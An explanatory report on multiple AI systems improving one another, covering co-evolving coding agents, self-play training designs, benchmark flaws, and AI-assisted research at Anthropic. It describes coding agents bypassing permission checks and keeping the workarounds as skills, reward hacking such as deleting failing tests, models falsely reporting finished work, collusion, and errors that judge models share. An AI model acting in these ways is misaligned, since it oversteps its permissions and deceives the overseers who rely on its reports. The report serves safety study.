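# Joint self-improvement by multiple AI systems and its alignment risks

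## What joint self-improvement means

In joint self-improvement, several AI systems change one another, or change themselves using what the others produce, and carry the changes into the next round. For example, one system may write the exercises on which another trains, while a third grades the answers. This approach is appealing because a system that learns alone, on fixed tasks with fixed feedback, can stop improving. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys designs in which a system's opponents, partners and tasks improve along with it. The safety question is what risks several systems add to those of a single self-improving system.

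### Models, agents and training

A model is a trained neural network. Training sets its weights, often billions of numbers, which determine how it responds to an input. The models discussed here mostly take in and produce text.

An agent is a model together with the instructions, tools, memory and program code that let it act over many steps. Engineers call everything around the model the harness. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) counts a model as an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when someone calls it once. An agent can therefore change through new model weights or through changes to the harness, such as a new note in memory or a rewritten tool, which don't alter the weights.

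Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A developer who wants better answers to legal questions collects good answers and adjusts the model's weights until it produces similar ones. This can also change how the model behaves on subjects far outside law.

In reinforcement learning, a model tries something and receives a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody has to supply the right answer. The reward may come from a program that runs tests, from people or from another model, and it usually captures only part of what the developer wants. For example, a coding model that loses reward for each failed test can raise its reward by fixing the bug or by deleting the test.

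### From recursive to joint self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps build a better one, which then helps build the next. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, when he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better machines. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea's later development. Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the term to systems that expand their capacity to improve, rather than their performance at some task. Jürgen Schmidhuber formalized the idea mathematically as the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite helps.

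Current usage is looser. Under the definition in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), a system need only help modify itself, keep the changes, and use the revised version for later work and further improvement. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that weak loops of this kind are arguably already running, with people still involved, in areas such as automated tuning of training settings and AI-assisted chip design. Companies have also automated parts of their AI research, but the claim that a loop runs with little human direction is much stronger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats that claim as uncertain and points out that AI doing a growing share of research labour does not by itself show that the process is self-sustaining.

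Good's idea does not require a single program that rewrites its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also notes that agents, people, automated evaluators and computers can together make up the thing that improves. Genewein and colleagues describe one mechanism that requires a group: agents specialise, the division of labour frees resources, and the group uses those resources to add agents and specialise further. They doubt that much of this happens yet. Specialisation in today's groups is often superficial, with one general model given different prompts, and the gains often come from running agents in parallel. A population, meaning all the systems that take part in the same improvement process, may contain far fewer different systems than its size suggests.

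### How long a change lasts

Each round of improvement starts with proposed changes. An acceptance test determines which ones are kept, and the next round starts from the result. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) sorts the outcomes into three forms by what survives the round. Its running example is a coding agent that gets past a permission check it should respect.

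In local improvement, the agent finds the workaround, finishes the task and saves nothing, so the unsafe action ends with the task. In persistent system adaptation, the agent saves the workaround as a reusable skill because the task earned a high score, and the skill is used in later tasks. A model trained on records of those tasks may learn the shortcut, and deleting the skill will not remove it from that model's weights. In recursive development, the agent revises the procedure for admitting new skills and drops the security check. Every later skill then goes through weaker screening, so the problem is no longer confined to one skill.

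With two systems, an improvement can be temporary in one and lasting in the other. Suppose agent A uses the workaround once and doesn't retain it, but agent B trains on the log of A's session. A later inspection of A would find nothing, even though the workaround persists in B.

Little published work covers the most far-reaching form. Chen and colleagues collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that nearly all study improvement against a fixed evaluator outside the system, usually with people auditing the outcomes. The survey covers only the industrial practice that laboratories publish, so it may miss the most advanced work. Zong and colleagues found that few designs with several changing systems revise their own improvement procedure. They single out RQGM, in which working agents and their evaluators evolve together while another agent uses feedback from both to steer later rounds.

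### Four ways in which one system changes another

Two systems, A and B, are enough to show how a change in one becomes a change in the other.

One AI system, A, can supply training data for another, B. For example, suppose A solves ten thousand maths problems, and a developer keeps the correct solutions and fine-tunes B on them. B gets better at maths, but it may also pick up A's style, the methods A uses most often and other patterns in the solutions. If B later produces training data for A, each system is helping to train the other.

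B can also influence A through judgement, a narrower channel in which B scores A's answers and the scores serve as A's reward. Even if A never sees text B wrote, training pushes it towards whatever B rates highly, including answers B rates highly by mistake. B can also decide whether a change to A's code is accepted. Chen and colleagues reserve the word "verifier" for checkers with guarantees, such as a program that checks formal proofs, and call a model that scores without such guarantees a "judge". In the work they surveyed, self-improvement is strongest where the checking is most rigorous.

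AI systems can share code, skills or memory without training, so their weights don't change. For example, system A works out how to read an awkward file format and writes the steps into a shared library, and system B loads them on its next task. This can happen within minutes, and people can read the library, whereas they can't read a set of weights. Some designs, such as group-evolving agents, pool the whole group's experience in this way.

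A and B can also train together as rivals or partners. If they are rivals, A might write prompts that try to trick B into a harmful answer, with a reward for A when the trick works and for B when it refuses. As B improves, some of A's old tricks stop working, which pushes A's training towards new ones. WaltzRL, one of the designs in the survey by Zong and colleagues, trains two agents as partners and rewards a critic only when its suggestions improve the other agent's next reply. Gong and colleagues call this mutual pressure reciprocal adaptation, and warn that an attacker and a defender may become specialised against each other while other kinds of attack go largely untested.

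Real designs mix these channels. TriPlay-RL, also in the survey, trains an attacker, a defender and an evaluator together, so the attacker and defender each have a rival and a judge that are also changing. After several rounds, explaining where the defender's behaviour came from means including the other two systems and whatever shaped them. A system's lineage is the record of the earlier systems, data and judgements that shaped it.

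Joint self-improvement requires AI systems to retain something from their interaction, so two agents that discuss a problem and keep nothing don't qualify. Zong and colleagues' definition of co-evolution is stricter. It requires at least two units to change, and each to keep influencing how the other changes. Fine-tuning system B once on the output of a finished system A doesn't meet this definition, but it can become one step in a joint process if B's output later feeds back into A.

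### The population as one changing object

Write $a_i^t$ for system $i$ after round $t$, weights and harness together. The state of a population of $M$ systems is then a list, and an improvement round is a rule $F$ that turns one list into the next:

$$X^t = (a_1^t, a_2^t, \ldots, a_M^t), \qquad X^{t+1} = F(X^t).$$

Zong and colleagues use a fuller version, whose rule also takes in the environment, the record of what the agents did, and their roles and lines of communication. The short form is enough to show the difficulty. Because $F$ works on the whole list, A's next version depends on B's current one, so a test of A alone leaves out part of what determines A's future.

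A toy case with invented numbers makes this concrete. Let $d_A$ and $d_B$ measure how far each system has strayed from its intended behaviour, and suppose that every round replaces them with

$$d_A' = 0.6\,d_A + 0.6\,d_B, \qquad d_B' = 0.6\,d_A + 0.6\,d_B.$$

A developer who tests A with a perfectly behaved partner holds $d_B$ at zero. An error of 1 in A then shrinks to 0.6, to 0.36, and to less than 0.08 after five rounds. B passes the same test. But when the two run together, each starting with an error of 1, the errors grow to 1.2, to 1.44, and to about 2.5 after five rounds. Both test results were correct, but neither test covered the case where both systems have errors.

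A partner's influence can also reduce errors. If the partner's error has a weight of −0.3 instead of 0.6, each system counteracts the other's mistakes, and a shared error of 1 falls to 0.3 in one round, faster than it would in either system alone. Whether adding systems increases risk depends on how they influence each other.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) similarly treats a group of adaptive agents as one dynamical system in which the agents' strategies are variables. It gives the example of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that provably reaches the best strategy under modest conditions when one agent learns alone. But when several agents with partly conflicting aims all use it, their strategies can cycle and never settle.

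### Properties that no member has

That report, which had more than forty contributors, leaves out risks that would arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. Its boldest claim is that groups of agents could develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual".

The claim about capabilities has experimental support, which Hammond and colleagues take from Jones and colleagues (2024). An adversary tried to produce vulnerable code using Claude 3 Opus, which was more capable but had strict safeguards, and a version of Llama 2 70B with its safeguards bypassed, which was less capable but more compliant. Individual models succeeded less than 3% of the time. When the adversary gave the difficult but innocent-looking parts to Claude and the harmful parts to Llama, the success rate was 43%. Separate safety tests of the two models would have missed this.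 However, the adversary directed the combination, and the models did not improve each other. Hammond and colleagues class the result as an accumulation of abilities, which they distinguish from behaviour that emerges in the group.

The case for group goals is weaker. Hammond and colleagues ascribe a goal to a group when doing so helps predict what the group does. For example, it helps to think of a termite colony as trying to build a mound, even if no single termite has that aim. In their hypothetical AI example, moderation bots on a social network, each built only to raise engagement or filter unwanted content, could together shift users' political views. They also raise the possibility that a group could act to preserve itself, or improve itself recursively even though no member could do so alone. They called the whole discussion "necessarily quite speculative" and knew of no example of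 collective agency among advanced AI agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, a summary from February 2025, likewise treated most of the dangers the researchers describe as future ones.

Joint self-improvement makes the claim harder to check. A developer can at least test a fixed group together before release. When the members change every round, a test result applies to the group as it was in that round, and the next accepted change may make it outdated.

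Four dangers recur in research on such populations. The first is drift, a gradual change in behaviour or goals away from what the developers intended. Drift is harder to notice when the systems learn mainly from one another and have few outside references, such as human judgements or a fixed test set. Second, traits can pass from one system to the next, sometimes through training data with no visible sign of them. Third, systems with similar training tend to make the same mistakes, so a second system judging the work may approve errors the first one missed. Fourth, systems that repeatedly work together may collude, coordinating in ways that serve them or their tasks against the interests of the people responsible for them.

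## How AI systems improve one another in current designs

In some working designs, agents rewrite their own harnesses and borrow from each other's attempts, while the models inside them stay the same. In others, one model writes exercises for another, and training on those exercises changes the weights. In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) treat evolution without human intervention as an aspiration rather than the norm. This fits the working systems, where people still choose the tasks and write the selection rules.

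### Group-Evolving Agents, step by step

*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) describes a population of coding agents that change as a group. An archive starts with one simple agent and stores every agent the process accepts. In each round, a program picks two agents from the archive as parents, and each parent produces one child. Only the harness changes, such as an agent's tools or the order in which it works through a task.

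The researchers wanted parents that code well but aren't all good at the same things, so the selection score combines performance with novelty. Performance, written $\alpha_i$ for agent $i$, is the agent's success rate on coding tasks. To measure novelty, the program records which of a set of probe tasks each agent solves, as a row of ones and zeros $z_i$, and compares two agents by the angle between their rows:

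$$d(i,j) = 1 - \frac{z_i \cdot z_j}{\|z_i\|\,\|z_j\|}.$$

If two agents each solve four tasks and have three of them in common, the distance between them is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. With no tasks in common it is 1. An agent's novelty is its average distance to its four nearest neighbours in the archive, and the program ranks agents by

$$\text{score}(i) = \alpha_i \sqrt{\text{nov}(i)}.$$

Suppose agent A has a performance of 0.6 and a novelty of 0.25. Its score is its performance times the square root of its novelty, or 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Agent B has a performance of 0.5 and a novelty of 0.49, so its score is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. B ranks higher even though it is the weaker coder. The square root limits the effect of novelty, since without it B's score would be 63% higher than A's instead of 17% higher.

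Novelty in this sense depends only on which tasks an agent solves. Two agents that solve the same tasks have a distance of zero, even if one fixes the bugs and the other passes the tests without fixing them.

Next, the program collects four things from each parent: the patches (code changes) already in its harness, its attempted fix for one randomly chosen task that it failed, the log of that attempt, and the test result. It pools this material and gives all of it to both parents, which is the first step where one agent influences changes to another.

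A reflection module, which runs on OpenAI's o1 model, reads the pool and writes directions for improving each agent. A second module turns the directions into a patch. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, the second module ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 for the first 20 rounds and on the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last 10. Both children draw on the same pool, but each patch is applied to a different parent's code, so the children can still differ.

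The child agents then go through tests of increasing size. The first stage has 10 tasks and removes any agent that fails to compile or solves none of them. The survivors attempt 50 more, and only the top two go on to the full set. This saves money, because testing makes up most of the cost of a run.

A child agent enters the archive if it compiles and shows basic coding ability. It doesn't have to beat its parents or pass a safety test, so a child whose patch removed a permission check could still enter. Agents with low selection scores rarely become parents, but those scores also measure only coding.

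Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the process could introduce unintended changes or code too complex to understand fully. They ran all experiments in isolated environments to limit damage. By the eighth iteration, when the process reached its best result on SWE-bench Verified, the patches had added 9,663 lines of code, which would have been a lot to review by hand.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

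*Group-Evolving Agents* builds on the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), whose agents don't share their experience. The earlier system takes up Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself, but drops the requirement to prove that each change helps. Instead, it makes the change and tests the result.

It starts with a single coding agent that has one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the program picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few children. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature, and adds it to its own code to create a child. As in Group-Evolving Agents, the child enters the archive only if it compiles and can still edit code.

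After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on a subset of SWE-bench Verified. On the full Polyglot benchmark, a set of coding tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, with o3-mini as the model during testing. Some of the agents' discoveries were mundane, such as viewing a file by line numbers instead of all at once, or replacing a short piece of text without rewriting the whole file. Others changed the workflow, for instance by having the agent make several attempts at a task and another model choose the best.

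Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the design to see which ones mattered. When the original agent made all the changes and never improved at making them, progress soon tapered off. Progress also suffered when the system kept only its latest version, because one bad change made later improvements harder.

The improvements also worked with other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model used during the search, the starting agent solved 19.0% of tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. A harness that evolved around one model can therefore change how another behaves, without training either model. The experiment measured only coding ability, so it does not show whether unwanted habits would also carry over.

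Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine may share an ancestor, but they never see other branches, so each line of descent is close to a single self-improving system. The researchers also prevented the agents from changing the archive or how parents were chosen, and the archive recorded every change. They reported no evidence of harmful behaviour, but warned that if the benchmark leaves out safety, self-improvement could amplify misalignment over successive generations.

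*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two related systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the productivity of an agent's descendants as a group, and Live-SWE-Agent revises its tools while it works. Other systems let agents edit the procedure that produces the changes. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names Hyperagents and Gödel Agent as examples.

### What sharing added

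To find out what pooled experience contributes, Weng and colleagues reran the Darwin Gödel Machine's design with newer models. That design produced one child agent per round, so they ran it for 60 rounds and the group design for 30. Both methods created about the same number of agents and switched to the stronger model at the same point.

The group design scored higher on both benchmarks, with 71.0% against 56.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 88.3% against 68.3% on Polyglot. Its SWE-bench Verified score was close to the 71.8% of the best comparable human-designed agent, and its Polyglot score was well above the 52.0% of Aider, a widely used coding agent.

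The two SWE-bench scores, 56.7% and 71.0%, can't come from the same set of tasks if each comes from a single test run. A score of 56.7% matches 34 of 60 tasks but no whole number of tasks out of 500, while 71.0% matches 355 of 500 but no whole number out of 60. A score on 60 tasks also has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, which is large compared with the 14-point gap between the two scores.

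The Polyglot scores raise a similar question. The researchers describe testing the agents on 50 tasks that weren't used to evolve them. But 88.3% matches 53 out of 60 tasks and isn't a possible score on 50, so the figure probably includes the ten tasks that were used.

A better comparison is between the fifth-best agents, which scored 58.3% in the group design and 45.0% in the baseline. These scores are consistent with solving 35 and 27 tasks out of 60. The gap suggests that sharing improved the leading agents generally and didn't just produce one lucky high scorer. A full run on SWE-bench Verified cost about $13,000 for each method, so few research teams are likely to repeat the experiment many times.

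Weng and colleagues identified nine tool features that drove the improvement. The best agent in the group design had eight of them, while the best baseline agent had five. The baseline population had also discovered the other four, but in branches that its best agent had no access to. The best agent in the group design drew on 17 earlier agents, compared with nine for the best baseline agent.

Sharing also sped up repairs. The researchers inserted bugs into an agent's harness and paired the agent with a healthy partner. Over five trials, the faulty agent recovered after 1.4 rounds on average, compared with five for an agent working alone. The researchers did not measure whether the fault spread to the partner.

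In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an unsafe change reaches only the descendants of the agent that made it. The group design adds a risk because any parent's patches and logs can shape its partner's child, so a harmful tool could spread across the population the same way useful ones did. This is an inference from the design, since the experiment tracked only features that raised scores. The lineage is also harder to check, because explaining the best agent requires inspecting 17 predecessors instead of nine.

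### A flawed benchmark

In SWE-bench Verified, an agent receives a bug report and a copy of the code, and its fix must pass tests it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for abandoning the benchmark, which the company had helped create.

The first concerns the tests. Engineers examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, all ones that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently, and found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). Correct fixes could fail because some tests required a particular function name that the bug report never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

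The second reason is that models had already seen some of the answers. OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and found that each could reproduce original fixes or details of the problem text for certain tasks. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited it too.

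This problem affects the comparison between the two evolving designs less than it affects their scores, because both used the same models and the same benchmark. However, these systems also use the benchmark to decide which agents become parents. If a new tool helps the model recall a fix it saw in training, an agent with that tool scores higher and is more likely to pass it on. The next round then builds on an improvement that may be useless on unfamiliar code.

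### One model in three roles

Unlike the coding agents, which keep their models' weights fixed, the process in *Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) updates the weights. This is a different team from the Chen, Wang and Qu who surveyed the field. The process uses a single small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in three roles. The Proposer writes a question, the Solver answers it, and the Judge scores both the question and the answer. The three roles have different prompts but share the same weights, and each training step updates those weights using the rewards from all three. Because the Judge is a model, the method also works on questions whose answers a program can't check.

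The Proposer's reward has three equal parts:

$$R_P = \tfrac{1}{3}\,R_{\text{quality}} + \tfrac{1}{3}\,(1 - \bar{R}_S) + \tfrac{1}{3}\,R_{\text{format}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{quality}}$ is the Judge's score for the question, and $\bar{R}_S$ is the average score the Judge gives to several of the Solver's answers, so the middle term rises as the Solver does worse. The last term rewards putting the question between the right markers, so that the program can find it. The Solver's reward gives equal weight to the Judge's score for its answer and to the answer's format. The Judge is rewarded only for format, and gets the full reward whenever it produces exactly one readable score.

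The Judge's reward doesn't depend on whether its scores are right. Its prompt contains strict instructions, such as giving at most 3 out of 10 to any answer with a factual or calculation error, but training doesn't reward it for following them. The Judge also shares weights with the Solver, so an update that makes the Solver better at earning high scores changes the Judge too.

The difficulty term can also give the Proposer a slightly higher reward for an impossible question than for a clear but easy one. In an invented example, the Judge gives an impossible question a quality of 0.2, and the Solver averages 0.1 on it. With a correct format, the Proposer earns (0.2 + 0.9 + 1)/3 = 0.70. For a clear but easy question with a quality of 0.9 and a Solver average of 0.9, it earns (0.9 + 0.1 + 1)/3 = 0.67.

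Chen and colleagues anticipated this and added a filter. A question enters the Solver's training pool only if the Judge rates its quality at 0.7 or above. This keeps the impossible question away from the Solver, but the Proposer is still rewarded for it, and the filter relies on the same Judge as the rest of the system. The filter mattered more than any other part they tested. Without it, the trained model's average over 22 benchmarks fell from 59.87 to 56.15.

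The original model averaged 55.33. The process raised this to 58.51 when it started from 16 questions the model had generated. The best result, 59.87, came from a starting pool of 967 questions taken from existing datasets, without their answers. In that version, the Proposer used an existing question as a reference about half the time. Using one every time lowered the average to 57.11, and never using one gave 58.18. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 967 questions with their correct answers lowered the original model's average to 53.87. The researchers attribute this drop to the dataset's small size and wide spread.

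These gains are modest and come from a small model, but all three roles contributed to them. Switching off training for any one role lowered performance by 2.0 to 2.6 points. The drop was largest when the Judge wasn't trained, even though the Judge is rewarded only for the format of its output. This is probably because the program assigns a neutral score when it can't read the Judge's output, and the other roles learn little from a neutral score.

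A fault can also spread between the roles. The researchers note that poor prompts may lead the Proposer to produce only open-ended writing tasks, and the model then does worse on most benchmarks. A single model trained on a fixed set of questions doesn't have this weakness, because it can't change the questions.

### Two models and a search engine

*Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026), from Meta and the University of Illinois, describes a version with two models and no judge. The models start as copies of the same one but train separately. One, the Proposer, writes questions and their answers, and the other, the Solver, tries to answer the questions. Both can search a copy of English Wikipedia.

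The Proposer begins with a passage. In one example, the passage was about Robert Holmes à Court, who had studied forestry at two universities. The Proposer asked where he graduated in 1962 and gave Massey University as the answer. Harder questions need several steps, or hops, each requiring another search. By default, 60% of the passages are used for questions with two to four hops.

The Solver then attempts the question $n$ times. If $k$ of its answers match the Proposer's, the Proposer receives

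$$r = \frac{n-k}{n-1} \quad \text{when } 0 < k < n,$$

and nothing when $k$ is 0 or $n$, plus up to 0.5 for correct format. With the five attempts that the researchers used, one match earns 1, two earn 0.75, three earn 0.5 and four earn 0.25. The Proposer does best with questions the Solver can only just manage. When the Solver improves, questions that used to pay well become too easy, and the Proposer has to find harder ones.

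The Solver gets a simpler reward of 1 if its answer exactly matches the Proposer's and 0 otherwise, with no independent check that the Proposer was right. If the Proposer has made a mistake, the Solver gets 1 for repeating it and 0 for finding the correct answer. The Proposer can also earn its maximum reward from a wrong answer, provided the Solver repeats the error once in five attempts. Yue and colleagues require the Proposer to support its answers with passages it has found, and give no difficulty reward when every attempt fails. They say these measures reduce incorrect answers but don't eliminate them.

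Training alternates between the two models for three rounds. In each round, the Proposer trains for 50 steps and writes a set of questions, and the Solver then trains on those questions for 50 steps. A standard method for training the Proposer would write four questions from each passage and compare their rewards, which takes 20 runs of the models, counting the Solver's attempts. Dr. Zero writes one question from each passage and compares its reward with those of other questions that have the same number of hops, which takes six runs. This cut the Proposer's training time per round from 10.58 hours to 4.16 on a machine with eight processors.

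The main comparison was with Search-R1, a search agent trained on questions and answers prepared by people, whereas Dr. Zero used no such data. Across seven question-answering benchmarks, the version of Dr. Zero with 3 billion weights gave exactly the right answer 32.6% of the time on average, against 32.7% for Search-R1. At 7 billion weights, the scores were 37.2% and 38.4%. Dr. Zero did better on simple questions and usually worse on those with several hops.

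Both Solvers gained little or nothing from later rounds. The smaller one scored 30.4% after the first round, then 31.9% and 32.6%. The larger one rose from 36.6% to 37.2%, then fell to 36.0%, so its headline figure comes from the second round. This is far from open-ended growth, but a test of two small models with a fixed copy of Wikipedia can't show what larger systems would do.

When the researchers removed the starting Wikipedia passage, the smaller Solver's score after one round dropped from 30.4% to 24.5%. The encyclopedia helps keep the questions tied to facts, but it isn't an outside reference for how the model should behave. For instance, it can't show the Solver which requests to refuse, and none of the seven benchmarks would reveal a change in what the Solver refuses. Yue and colleagues list protection against reward hacking (earning high scores in unintended ways) and growing bias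 as future work. A later experiment on a Dr. Zero system measured a loss of safety.

### Where people still come in

The "zero" in such names refers to the absence of training examples, but the systems still depend on human input. People wrote the encyclopedia, the prompts, and much of the text from which the original models learned. The designs differ in how directly human work determines which changes are kept. For the coding agents, tests from real software projects score every child. For the two question-setting designs, most of the reward during training comes from another model's output, and human-made benchmarks measure the result outside the training loop.

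| Design | What passes between systems | What the next round keeps | Where human information enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Code, from parent to child only | New harness code, in an archive of agents that compile and can edit code | Benchmark tasks and tests; fixed rules for the archive and the choice of parents |
| Group-Evolving Agents | Patches, attempted fixes, logs and test results, pooled between two parents | New harness code, in an archive of agents that compile and can code | Benchmark tasks and tests; the formula for choosing parents |
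| Multi-Agent Evolve | Questions, answers and scores, between three roles of one model | Updated shared weights; questions that the Judge rates at 0.7 or above | Scoring instructions and format rules; in some versions, 967 existing questions without answers |
| Dr. Zero | Questions with proposed answers one way; the Solver's success rate the other way | Updated weights in two separate models | Wikipedia passages and search results; prompts, format rules and the mix of question types |

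## AI research agents that help build the next model

At AI companies, copies of the current model write code, run experiments, produce training data and grade results for its successor, while people set the priorities and approve the outcome. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe the safety part of this work as a chain in which copies of Agent N help human researchers align and assess Agent N+1, which then helps with Agent N+2.

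AI research agents are mostly copies of one model, so they are far less varied than their number suggests. The model they help build eventually takes over their jobs.

### From a research idea to the next model

On impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples, according to OpenAI figures that Bowkis and colleagues cite. Suppose a company's current model has a similar problem: it often claims to have finished coding tasks that it left incomplete. The head of research decides that the next model must do this less often.

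In this invented example, an agent proposes training the next model on conversations in which an assistant admits that it couldn't finish a task. A blind spot in the current model can already make this proposal flawed. If the model doesn't recognise a skipped test as unfinished work, it probably won't propose examples about skipped tests.

Other copies write the code and build an honesty test. This work is harder to check than it looks because it involves many small judgements. In automated red teaming, where agents try to provoke bad behaviour from a model, they decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret the result. Bowkis and colleagues also describe a mistake that a human researcher would be unlikely to make. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would let the model know that it is in a test. A file called "honesty_test.py" could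 likewise make the next model look more honest than it is.

The agents then generate thousands of training conversations, and other copies of the same model grade them. If that model tends to accept the words "all tests pass" without checking that the tests ran, the copies writing the conversations may include that claim and the copies grading them may approve it. The next model then learns the habit that the project was meant to remove.

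Finally, an agent summarises the results, and a person decides whether the data goes into the training run. That person probably reads the summary and a sample of the conversations. Current models sometimes oversell incomplete work, and reviewers who receive a lot of AI-generated research may feel pressure to read it quickly.

A single agent could make the same mistake at every step. Spreading the work over many copies of it produces more output, which makes human review harder. It also makes a shared mistake look like agreement, because the proposal, the test result and the grades all support the same conclusion. A reviewer who treats them as three independent checks will be too confident.

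### How much of the work Claude does

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which develops Claude. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May. That share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code.

Engineers at the company also produce far more code than they used to. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, a typical engineer's daily amount of merged code in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times the 2024 level. Anthropic acknowledges that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more lines of code don't necessarily mean more useful work.

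Kwa (2026) estimated how writing eight times as much code affects research output. He assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before, and accounted for coding being only part of a researcher's job. Every economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, disagree. He also notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

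Writing code is different from deciding what to do with it. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. If these models tend to overrate Claude's contributions, the 26% is too high, and a later model with the same tendency would not correct the error.

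### METR's assessment

METR also conducted an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). A small team reviewed test scores for released and unreleased models, staffing and computing data, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. At double the pace, one year brings roughly as much measured progress as two years did before, which doesn't mean that the models became twice as capable.

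The calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, this index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica reports that the estimate varies more widely, from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The index also measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other work.

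Some of the evidence comes from unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's documentation for an earlier release, Haiku 5.5, gave a speed-up of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the old pace is 1, the new pace is 2, and AI supplies 80% of the increase, then the pace without AI would be about 1.2, so AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. This is compatible with Anthropic's August risk report, in which, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that AI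 had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

Employees gave much higher estimates. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor. METR (2026) had raised similar doubts in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, which found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

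People still direct the work. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as new information came in.

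Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

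METR and Anthropic also interpreted the company's warning signs differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. After reading the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the company seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

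### Open-ended research

METR's headline figure concerns well-specified tasks, but much research has no known answer to check against. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues took research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and gave them to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the unpublished work rejected both of the resulting studies. Repeating one study with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result.

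The two case studies suggest that the share of code an AI system writes is a poor guide to the share of research it can do, though two cases are too few to establish a failure rate and newer models may do better. The original authors were also unusually good reviewers because they had worked on the same questions. A company that uses agents to explore new questions won't always have such reviewers.

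### Whether the feedback sustains itself

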